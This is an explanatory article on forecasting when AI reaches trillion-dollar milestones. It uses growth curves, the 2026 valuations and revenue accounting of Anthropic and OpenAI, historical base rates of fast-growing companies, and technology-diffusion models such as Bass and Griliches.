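# Using past growth curves and technology adoption rates to forecast when AI reaches trillion-dollar economic milestones

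## What is being forecast: the possible meanings of a trillion-dollar milestone

A growth curve is a line through past measurements of a quantity, such as a company's sales, the number of homes with electricity or a country's output. Forecasters extend the line to estimate when the quantity will reach a given size. For artificial intelligence, a common target is a trillion dollars, either in a company's market value or in annual sales.

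Extrapolating from past growth is appealing because it needs very little theory. Whatever has made a company grow so far, such as customers recommending the product or revenue paying for more capacity, will probably keep working for a while. People can also usually agree on past figures more easily than on opinions about the technology. The weakness is that the method doesn't show how long the growth will continue.

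People care about the date because they take it as a sign of how fast AI will change the economy. If AI systems do a large part of the world's work, somebody will presumably pay for it, and the payments should appear as revenue. Gradualists expect this revenue to appear and rise continuously well before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Others think that capable systems could arrive before the revenue does. The two sides need to agree on what would count as reaching the milestone, and "a trillion dollars" alone is too vague for that.

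### Doubling times and ceilings

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. It then has a constant doubling time. A company with $10 billion of yearly revenue that doubles every year will have $20 billion after one year, $40 billion after two and $80 billion after three. To find when it reaches a milestone M from a starting level R₀ with doubling time d, count the doublings:

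time to milestone = d × log₂(M / R₀)

From $10 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of 100, or about 6.6 doublings, so this company arrives in 6.6 years.

Nothing doubles forever. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling K, such as the total that customers would ever spend on the product. Its formula is R(t) = K / (1 + (K/R₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d)), where d is now the doubling time at the very start. Here is the same company with no ceiling and with two different ones, in billions of dollars:

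| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of $2,000 billion | Ceiling of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| 3 | 80 | 77 | 70 |
| 5 | 320 | 277 | 198 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 783 | 362 |

The columns are almost the same for the first two years, and an ordinary good or bad quarter could hide the difference. But the first company passes a trillion dollars after 6.6 years, the second after 7.6 years, and the third never does.

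The doubling formula also shows how much the choice of counting method changes the forecast date. If one method gives a figure c times as large as another, its forecast date is earlier by d × log₂(c), where d is the doubling time. A method that gives twice the figure therefore makes the date one doubling time earlier.

### Prices, sales and benefits

The easiest trillion-dollar milestone to reach is a valuation, the price investors put on a whole company. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train and run most large AI models, passed $1 trillion in 2023. Its valuation was $3.6 trillion on 19 November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). A chip maker's valuation depends on how much other companies spend on building AI, and they can spend heavily for years before revenue from their own customers covers the investment.

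An AI developer can also be just one part of a larger company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, owns xAI, which develops the Grok models (*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*). SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026 at nearly $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from the share price how much of that value comes from xAI. If the milestone is worded loosely enough to count any trillion-dollar company that does its own AI research, Microsoft reached it years before ChatGPT existed.

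The narrow version of the milestone is a trillion-dollar valuation for a company that only develops and sells AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came close in May 2026, when a private funding round valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) reports that it sold shares to the public at $83 each and that they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At $83 a share, the company was worth more than a trillion dollars on either of the usual share counts.

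It is harder to tell how close OpenAI is to a trillion dollars, because it is private and its official valuation changes only when it sells new shares. A pre-money valuation excludes the new investors' cash, and a post-money valuation includes it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a $730 billion pre-money valuation. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, and Financial Express (2026) gives the valuation as $852 billion post-money, the sum of the pre-money valuation and the investment.

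OpenAI's next funding round was still open when last reported on, in early December 2026. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and it cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. On 6 November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the first instalment at $11 billion. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gave a figure of $15 billion, but this is weak evidence because it came from a social-media post that credited CNBC.

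Later accounts differ. Hindustan Times (2026), carrying a Wall Street Journal article from early December, treated the valuation as settled, writing that OpenAI's "latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion". Exame reported on 1 December that talks were continuing and the deadline had been extended, and on 4 December onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) still described the round as ongoing and gave the previous round's valuation as $852 billion. The likeliest explanation seems to be that some investors had bought in at the new price while OpenAI was still looking for the rest, which would make these accounts compatible. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) describes the $1.25 trillion as pre-money, so the final figure would be a little higher. OpenAI therefore reached a trillion dollars by 6 November, about two weeks before Anthropic, if any reported sale of new shares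 counts, but had still not reached it a month later if the round must be complete.

A trillion dollars in annual revenue is much harder to reach than a trillion-dollar valuation, since a valuation is based largely on expected future sales. No AI developer is close to that revenue. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, and Exame reports that OpenAI expected $35 billion for the whole year.

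For the industry as a whole, the difficulty is deciding which companies to count. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a repost of rather hostile market commentary, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October at $81 billion, and onvista gives a similar figure. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total for the two companies to about $131 billion. If the forecaster also adds cloud companies and chip makers, the total counts the same money more than once, because a customer pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for computing, and Google pays its own suppliers. The revenue of an industry defined that broadly could pass a trillion dollars while the final customers paid far less.

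Economists avoid the double counting by adding up value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. The sum over all firms in a country is roughly its gross domestic product. AI's contribution to world output is the difference between actual output and what output would have been without AI. Output without AI has to be estimated with a model, so this version of the milestone can have no official date.

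Even value added includes almost none of the benefit people get from products they use for free. OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, according to Exame, so more than a billion people use its products without paying. If each of them valued the service at around $900 a year, their benefit alone would total about a trillion dollars. The $900 is illustrative, and the true value might be a tenth of that, or higher for some users.

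| What reaches a trillion dollars | Case | Date met, or latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation of an AI chip maker | Nvidia | 2023; $3.6 trillion on 19 November 2026 (Marketplace) |
| Valuation of a company that contains an AI developer | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Listing in June 2026, at nearly $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times) |
| Valuation of a company that only develops AI, listed | Anthropic | 19 November 2026, the first day of trading (Anthropic) |
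| Valuation of a company that only develops AI, private | OpenAI | $852 billion in the completed round of March 2026; $1.25 trillion in a round still open on 4 December (onvista) |
| One developer's yearly revenue | Anthropic, OpenAI | Not met; $33.24 billion in nine months of 2026 (Financial Express) and $35 billion expected for 2026 (Exame) |
| The industry's yearly revenue | AI developers | No agreed total; about $131 billion annualized for Anthropic and OpenAI together, in autumn 2026 |
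| Value added to world output | All users of AI | No agreed measurement |
| Benefit to users who do not pay | ChatGPT and similar services | No agreed measurement |

### One share price, several valuations

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, but there is more than one way to count the shares. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would sell its shares at between $70 and $78. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters calculation, reported a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, while Financial Express, following CNBC, reported about $1.404 trillion. Both used the top price of $78, so the valuations imply that Reuters counted roughly 13.1 billion shares and CNBC 18.0 billion.

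The smaller count covers shares outstanding, which already have owners. The larger count, used for the fully diluted valuation, adds shares that the company owes or may issue later. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) reports two of these additions from Anthropic's filing: 1.77 billion shares that employees can buy through options, at an average of $2.91 each, and 1.03 billion that they will receive as stock awards once they meet certain conditions. Freedom Bunker reports a third, 2.05 billion shares reserved for future grants.

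At the final price of $83, the roughly 13.2 billion outstanding shares are worth $1.10 trillion. Including the options and awards brings the total to about $1.33 trillion, and adding the reserve brings it to $1.50 trillion, the number in most headlines. There is a good case for including the options and awards, because people hold those claims and will almost certainly use them. Option holders would pay $2.91 for a share worth $83, and their payments would bring the company only about $5 billion. The case for including the reserve is weaker, because the roughly $170 billion it adds doesn't belong to anyone in particular.

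The choice of share count matters most near the threshold. At $70, the bottom of the November range, Anthropic would have been worth about $915 billion on outstanding shares and about $1.26 trillion fully diluted, so a forecast of a trillion-dollar listing would have been wrong on the first count and right on the second. After the sale, including the extra shares the underwriters bought, the company reaches $1 trillion at a share price of about $75 on outstanding shares and about $55 fully diluted. The fully diluted count is 1.38 times the outstanding count, a gap equal to nearly half a doubling time in the doubling formula.

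Writers also switch share counts in the middle of a comparison. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the valuation passed $2 trillion on the first day and fell to $1.27 trillion by the close, but the first figure is fully diluted and the second is not. The two figures imply a drop of more than a third, while the share price fell about 16 percent, from a high of $115 to $97.17. The Paypers gives the closing value both ways, as about $1.3 trillion without full dilution and $1.8 trillion with it.

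The company's share price rose 32 percent from the private round in May, from $58.90 to $78. The earlier price comes from Freedom Bunker and is adjusted for a later share split. Comparing the round's $965 billion valuation with $1.02 trillion would be a similar mistake, because it suggests a rise of only 6 percent. At $58.90 a share, $965 billion implies over 16 billion shares, far more than were outstanding, so the private valuation was already close to a diluted one. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) ranks the company among the twelve largest listed ones at $1.4 trillion without saying which share count it uses, although a listed company's market value usually covers only its outstanding shares.

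### Run rate and booked revenue

AI companies mostly publicise a run rate, or annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Booked revenue is what the company earned over the year under accounting rules. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is much higher than its booked revenue. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion and the run rate it was quoting at the time at more than $9 billion. OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion was half the $70 billion run rate it hoped to reach by December.

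Growth alone can make a company's run rate twice its revenue for the year, so a gap that large isn't evidence of trickery. If revenue grows at a constant percentage rate and ends the year g times as high as it began, the year's total is (1 − 1/g) / ln g of the closing run rate. That is 72 percent for a company that doubles and about 50 percent for one that grows fivefold. A company that doubles every year would reach a trillion-dollar run rate nearly six months before it had brought in a trillion dollars in revenue over any twelve months. Requiring those twelve months to be a calendar year could add several more months.

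Companies also calculate run rates in different ways. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, as of March 2026 both companies multiplied four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic added its monthly subscriptions times 12. Other firms extrapolate from a quarter or add up the value of contracts for the coming year. Extrapolating from a quarter gives a lower figure for Anthropic, since four times its third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, compared with the $81 billion it claimed at the end of October. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University whom 董 quotes, likens the attention to these figures to poring over a kindergartner's report card.

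### Gross and net sales through cloud partners

Many customers buy AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps part of the payment. The AI developer can record the whole payment as revenue and the provider's share as a cost (gross), or record only the part it receives (net). Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, gives the example of a customer who spends $1 through a cloud partner, for which OpenAI would record its 20-cent share and Anthropic the full dollar.

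Both treatments comply with American accounting rules, under which the choice depends on who the real seller is. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers itself the primary provider of what the customer buys, while OpenAI considers Microsoft the provider for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI reports revenue from its direct sales before deducting the 20 percent it owes Microsoft, so only part of its revenue is reported net.

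Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), a Bloomberg article on the company's filing, reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud companies, and that fees to such partners had risen by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that $2.7 billion from the half-year's total revenue of $16.3 billion would lower it by about a sixth. If revenue doubles every year, a reduction of that size delays reaching a given milestone by about three months.

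One can instead raise OpenAI's figure to match Anthropic's method. In April Albergotti put the difference at up to $8 billion of annualized revenue. By December onvista put OpenAI at $61 to $63 billion with partner sales and about $50 billion without them. These estimates may not be very good. The investors in 董's account tried the conversion and concluded that they lacked the information to do it properly. Damodaran accepts either method as long as a company sticks to it. That is enough for following one company's revenue over time, but it doesn't help in adding the revenues of two companies that use different methods.

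### Writing the milestone down

Forecasters can settle most of these disputes in advance by fixing the quantity, the counting rule, the source and the treatment of brief peaks.

A forecast should specify the kind of company as well as the measure. It should also specify how to settle the question if a bigger company buys the developer. xAI, for example, now belongs to SpaceX, so there is no market price to settle a question about xAI's own valuation. A forecast for a distant date also needs to specify which year's dollars it uses, because with inflation of 3 percent, a trillion dollars ten years from now buys what $744 billion buys today.

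For a listed company, the natural measure is market value based on shares outstanding, because that count excludes stock that no one has received. For a private company, it is the post-money valuation of a completed round, with a note that private rounds tend to use a more inclusive share count. For revenue, four consecutive quarters of booked revenue is better than any run rate, and the question should specify gross or net.

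Company filings are the best source. Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at around $70 billion until October, when *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. A question that relied on the earlier reports would have been off by about $20 billion. Albergotti had warned in April that leaked figures rarely match what companies report once they go public.

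A valuation milestone needs to be defined by closing price and a minimum duration, so that brief peaks don't count. Anthropic's fully diluted valuation passed $2 trillion for part of one morning but finished the day well below that. SpaceX closed its first day at $2.1 trillion, according to Marketplace, and was back to about $1.95 trillion by November.

A usable question about valuation might then ask whether, before a stated date, a company that earns most of its revenue from its own AI models will have a market value above $1 trillion on ten consecutive trading days. Market value would be the official closing price times the shares outstanding in the company's latest regulatory filing. This wording excludes SpaceX, and also OpenAI while it stays private. Anthropic's first close put its value well above $1 trillion, but its shares later fell below $83 for a time, so the date it met the full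 condition depends on whether any early close was under about $75.

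## Base rates from companies that grew fast

Once a forecaster has worded a milestone precisely, they can look up how often companies have done something similar. For revenue growth, the forecaster has to choose which companies are eligible, the revenue at which a company enters the count, the multiple it must then grow by, and the number of years it has to do so. The eligible companies that reached the starting revenue are the reference class, and the share of them that grew by the multiple in time is the base rate.

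Suppose 300 US companies have reached $10 billion in yearly revenue (the 300 is a guess, for illustration) and none grew tenfold in the next three years. The observed rate is zero, but the true chance could be above zero. When none of N companies did so, a rule of thumb puts the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval at 3/N, which is 1 percent for 300 companies.

The four choices give a forecaster a lot of discretion. One who already has a company in mind can easily pick the starting size and the window to fit it, and a reference class that narrow will often be empty.

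### Reaching $10 billion, then $100 billion

In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI published *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, which contains the count of fast-growing companies most directly relevant to AI. The count covers US companies over the previous fifty years and excludes growth that came mainly from mergers.

Epoch found four companies that went from under $1 billion of revenue to over $10 billion in three years. Google did it between 2002 and 2005, Uber between 2014 and 2017, and Cheniere Energy, a natural gas exporter, between 2015 and 2018 during the US gas boom. Moderna was the fastest, because the pandemic made its vaccine sales jump in 2021. OpenAI passed $1 billion in 2023 and was on course to pass $10 billion in 2025, so its growth up to then was very fast but had precedents. Of the four, only Google reached $100 billion, and none of the others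 had passed $40 billion at the time of the count.

Seven companies grew their annual revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in a decade or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median growth was 1.3× a year. Nvidia's eight years are misleading, though, because almost all of the growth came in two years near the end, when its revenue started at about $28 billion and slightly more than doubled each year.

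Epoch also searched for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year, starting from above $10 billion in 2024 dollars. Besides Nvidia, it found only two. Gilead Sciences grew from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere grew from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Both companies' revenues levelled off and fell over the next two years.

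### OpenAI's projection for 2028

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI projected about $100 billion of revenue for 2028. It expected $13 billion for 2025 and growth of 2.3×, 2× and 1.6× in the next three years, which gives $96 billion. Ma (2025) notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* that an earlier projection had revenue reaching $100 billion in 2029, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested 2027 when a podcast host mentioned 2028 or 2029.

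The table shows how long OpenAI would need if it grew at the pace of the companies in Epoch's count. The last column extends each pace to a trillion dollars in yearly revenue, which no company has reached.

| Pace | Growth per year | Years from $13 billion to $100 billion | Years from $13 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven US companies | 1.30× | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| Tesla and Meta | 1.39× | 6.2 | 13.2 |
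| ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok | 1.58× | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Nvidia's two best years | 2× | 2.9 | 6.3 |

OpenAI's plan required it to grow for three years at nearly Nvidia's fastest pace. Epoch concluded that this would "probably not" happen. In an article on base rates, the investment manager Eaton Vance put the historical frequency of such growth below 0.1%, but added that base rates can change and that ChatGPT had gained users unusually fast.

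Epoch's main counterargument was that OpenAI was still tripling its revenue every year, so its growth could slow considerably and it would still reach the target on time. Epoch also roughly estimated how much revenue was available. If tasks that people can do remotely make up 20 percent of a world output of $110 trillion, AI makes that work 10 percent more productive, and OpenAI captures 10 percent of the gain, OpenAI would earn $220 billion. All three percentages are uncertain, and halving each of them lowers the total to under $30 billion.

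A year later the projection looks less extreme. OpenAI expected $35 billion in revenue for 2026, compared with the $30 billion its plan implied, although it missed its more ambitious run-rate target for the end of the year. From $35 billion it needs to grow 1.7× a year to reach $100 billion in 2028. Nvidia grew faster than that from a slightly smaller base, but one precedent is weak support for a forecast.

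### How long fast growth lasts

Epoch's count includes few companies. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) covers many more, using US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. Among the larger companies, the cutoff for the top 2 percent was sales growth of 48 percent over one year, but only 28 percent a year over five years. Growing 28 percent a year for five years multiplies sales by 3.4, whereas OpenAI planned to multiply its sales by nearly eight in three years. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the paper measures sales per share and assumes that investors reinvest their dividends in the stock.

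The same authors tested whether fast growers stay fast. Half of companies beat the median each year, so if one year's growth did not predict the next, 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent, would beat it five years in a row. For sales growth, 6.3 percent of the surviving companies did so, about twice the share expected by chance. Companies that had already beaten the median for five years were more likely to do it again, with 13.7 percent beating it for another five.

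This gives some support to extrapolating revenue, but not much, since 86 percent of companies with five good years behind them failed to repeat the run. A company also needed sales growth of only around 11 percent to beat the median, so the test covers mostly steady performers and few companies that double every year. Earnings growth did not persist, as 3.0 percent of companies had a five-year run, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company can keep sales growing by cutting prices or opening new markets, while competition reduces its profits.

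### Size and the spread of growth rates

Large companies rarely double, and the pattern is regular enough to put into a formula. Stanley and colleagues, in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (1996), found that the spread of yearly growth rates narrows with sales as a power law. A longer paper by the same team, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Scaling behavior in economics*, gives the details for US manufacturers from 1974 to 1993. Write S for a company's sales and σ for the standard deviation of its logarithmic growth rate, ln(next year's sales / this year's sales). Then

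σ(S) = σ₀ × (S / S₀)^(−0.20)

where σ₀ is the spread at some reference size S₀. The exponent has an uncertainty of 0.03. A company with 100 times the sales therefore has 100^0.20 = 2.5 times less spread. If a large company were a bundle of unrelated small businesses, good and bad years would cancel out more thoroughly, the exponent would be 0.5 and the spread would shrink tenfold. The average growth rate hardly depended on size.

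Amaral and colleagues also found that growth rates of companies of similar size follow a tent-shaped distribution, which has more extreme years than a bell curve. Under it, the chance of growing by more than a factor m in a year, for m above the typical growth, is

P = ½ × exp(−√2 × (ln m − r) / σ)

where r is the typical logarithmic growth rate. As a worked example, take typical growth of 11.3 percent, so r = ln 1.113 = 0.107, and a spread of 0.12 at $10 billion of sales. Both are roughly in line with the one-year percentiles that Chan and colleagues give for large firms. For a doubling, m = 2:

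| Yearly sales | Spread σ | Chance of doubling within a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.30 | 1 in 31 |
| $1 billion | 0.19 | 1 in 160 |
| $10 billion | 0.12 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.08 | 1 in 110,000 |

Epoch's list gives a very rough check on the $10 billion row. If 200 US companies were above that size in an average year (another guess), fifty years contain 10,000 company-years, and Epoch's four doublings are a rate of 1 in 2,500. The last row is less reliable. Amaral and colleagues report that extreme years are somewhat more common than the formula predicts, and this error matters most far out in the tail. Multiplying the yearly chances also won't give the odds of several doublings in a row, because sales growth persists. Two of Epoch's four doublings were in consecutive years at Nvidia.

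### Weaknesses of the record

Epoch had no complete database of company revenues. It relied largely on asking three AI models for examples and checking some of the answers by hand, so it may have missed cases that would make OpenAI's plan look less unusual.

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem. Of the 2,900 companies that Chan and colleagues could follow in an average year, only 1,265 were still in the sample ten years later. Median sales growth was 10.9 percent a year among companies that lasted the decade and 8.4 percent among those that disappeared in its second half. Epoch's seven companies are a far more selective group, because they were included for having reached $100 billion. A forecaster who applies their median growth rate of 1.3× a year to OpenAI is therefore assuming that OpenAI will reach $100 billion too.

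The same objection applies to Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, which uses the time five companies took to reach $100 billion: 28 years for Microsoft, 18 for Amazon, 14 for Google, 11 for Facebook and 6 for ByteDance. It models a speed-up of roughly 40 percent per decade and concludes that an AI developer could reach that mark within four years. The speed-up may well be real, since six of Epoch's seven companies also crossed $100 billion in the last fifteen years. But a sample of five successes that leaves out all the failures can't establish its rate.

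Part of any such trend comes from using a fixed dollar threshold. Inflation makes the threshold easier to cross, but Epoch seems to have corrected for that, since Google's 2005 revenue of roughly $6 billion is close to $10 billion in 2024 dollars. Real economic growth also makes it easier to cross, so Epoch suggests measuring revenue as a share of GDP instead.

Limiting the sample to US companies also affects the record. Epoch did this to hold market access and the supply of capital roughly constant. Abroad, it found one company that stood out, ByteDance, which grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in five years, compared with seven for the fastest US company.

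It's also unclear whether an AI developer is comparable to these companies. Epoch thinks Google is the closest match for OpenAI because both sell software. But the companies that doubled from above $10 billion were a drug company, a gas exporter and a chip maker, each meeting a surge in demand. Nvidia is the most encouraging precedent, but it isn't independent evidence, because its two big years came from selling chips for the same AI boom.

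### Anthropic's growth against the record

Anthropic has since gone from under $1 billion in annual revenue to well over $10 billion in two calendar years, faster than any of Epoch's four companies except Moderna. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, up 1,089 percent, which implies about $390 million for 2024. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion.

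Calendar years can hide when growth happened, so it helps to use rolling twelve-month totals. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026) reports Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 as $2.545 billion. That leaves about $2.05 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and gives $35.3 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that this total was up about 1,200 percent from a year earlier, or thirteenfold. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' share as revenue, but growth would still be around tenfold after subtracting a sixth for partner fees.

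This growth doesn't count as a doubling from above $10 billion, because Anthropic was below that threshold at the end of 2025 and far past it a year later. Any later doubling will count. Nairametrics' *Anthropic’s revenue surges 1,360% to $11.5 billion as IPO looms* (2026) reports a projection of $190 to $200 billion for 2028. If the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and reaching the projection would take almost two consecutive doublings from a base nearly twice Nvidia's.

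Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) accounts for this by adding the two companies' revenue run rates. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5× by August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Anthropic's gains at OpenAI's expense can't explain growth in the total, though the total mixes Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's partly net revenue.

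For large companies, one such case barely changes the base rate, which goes from none in 300 to one in 301. It has a much larger effect on the probability that AI developers belong in that class. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10 percent chance that leading AI developers' growth follows a different distribution, in which a year like Anthropic's has a 20 percent chance, compared with 0.1 percent for ordinary companies. Bayes' rule gives posterior odds of (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.001), or about 22 to 1 in favour of the different distribution. This calculation overstates the odds if the forecaster picked Anthropic because it grew, since a new class of AI developers has to include the ones that stayed small.

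A forecaster can infer little from those odds about how long the growth will last. Gilead and Cheniere also broke the normal pattern, but their revenues were falling within two years. You and Bye consider a milder scenario for AI, in which coding tools produce a one-time surge followed by slower growth, as happened after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic's quarterly growth had already slowed by the third quarter of 2026, and the company warned in its prospectus that a slowdown could come "more rapidly than we anticipate", according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

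## How fast earlier technologies spread and began to pay

How long AI revenue will keep growing depends on how many customers are left to win and how much each will end up buying, and company records can't show either. Adoption histories record how many people, firms or countries use a technology each year, and forecasters use them to estimate how long a new one will take to spread.

Three dates in these histories are easy to confuse. First use is when anyone in a given country or industry starts using the technology. Wide use is when a large share of possible users, for example half, have it. Economic gain is when the technology visibly raises output per worker or a similar statistic. These dates can be decades apart, so comparing the first use of AI with the economic gain from electricity will make AI look very fast whether or not it is.

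### The Bass model

The standard model of how a product spreads comes from marketing. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that people buy a new product either on their own initiative or because others already have it. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the chance that a remaining one adopts next is

p + qF

where p is the coefficient of innovation, the pull of the product itself and its advertising, and q is the coefficient of imitation. The share of eventual adopters who join per year is this chance times the share still left:

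dF/dt = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

At first there are few adopters to imitate, and near the end there are few people left to persuade, so adoption is fastest somewhere in the middle. The peak comes at

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

In the Bass model with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, new adoptions peak ln(12.67) / 0.41, or about 6.2, years after launch. By then 46 percent of eventual adopters have the product.

| Years after launch | Share of eventual adopters |
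|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 6.2 (peak) | 46% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 15 | 97% |

If p is zero and a few people already have the product, the model reduces to the ordinary logistic curve, with an initial doubling time of ln 2 / q. For q = 0.38 that is 1.8 years.

The timing is sensitive to p, which is hard to measure because it matters most when there are few adopters. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing research notes, gives average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53. For developed countries it gives a p of 0.001 and a q of 0.51, which put the peak at 12.2 years instead of 6.2. With those values, less than 1 percent of the eventual adopters have joined after three years.

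Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and reported good predictions of the size and timing of the sales peak, although it is easier to match a completed sales history than to forecast one still in progress. The model also takes the number of eventual adopters as given, and forecasters usually can't estimate that number well in the early years. It covers only first purchases, so it leaves out how much customers spend afterwards, which is most of what a forecast for AI needs to estimate.

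### Profit and the speed of adoption

Bass treated p and q as properties of the product, but the same product can spread at very different speeds in different places. The classic example is hybrid corn, seed from crosses between genetically unlike plants, which reached American farmers commercially in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the seed's use by state and by smaller crop-reporting district, which summarized each area's history in three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it spread, and the ceiling it approached.

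Griliches explained that hybrid corn seed went on sale at different times in different areas because breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each area and seed producers had to start selling there. Producers went first to the areas where they expected to earn the most. Once the seed was on sale, how quickly its use spread and the level it eventually reached depended at least partly on how much a farmer gained by switching. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) concluded that differences in profitability explain the geographic differences in use.

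A single adoption curve for the whole economy is therefore probably too crude for forecasting AI. AI is likely to spread fastest where it saves a lot of expensive work and buyers can easily check the results, as in programming, and more slowly where the savings are small or mistakes do serious harm.

Griliches later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with a curve driven only by the passage of time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability. The difference matters for a product that keeps getting better or cheaper, because each improvement makes it profitable for new users and raises the ceiling on adoption. AI models improve several times a year, so a curve fitted to last year's users may be based on a product that is no longer sold.

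### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on first use. It estimates when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which sets out the method in detail, gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

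Nobody recorded the date of first use in most countries, but a model can estimate it from the shape of later growth. In the model, use of a technology grows steeply just after it arrives, then slows towards a steady trend. If growth is slowing quickly in one country and hardly at all in another with similar income, the first country probably got the technology more recently. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

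For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method gave an implausible adoption date, more than ten years before the technology was invented. The analysis uses only the 836 estimates that were both plausible and precise. The averages are more reliable than the date for any one country.

The lags between invention and adoption have become much shorter. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. A technology invented ten years after another had a lag 4.3 years shorter in the average country. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

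Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
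| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

AI isn't among the 31 technologies, but a forecaster can extend their fitted trend to it. For a technology invented in 2022, the trend across all 31 gives a typical lag of about 8 years. The trend for inventions since 1990 gives about a year and a half, but it is based on only three generations of mobile network. Solar power and electric vehicles show that a recent invention can still spread slowly, at least when it needs new equipment. The measured lag also depends heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric vehicle from a 1973 General Motors prototype, and an AI forecaster could start from the first neural networks or from ChatGPT.

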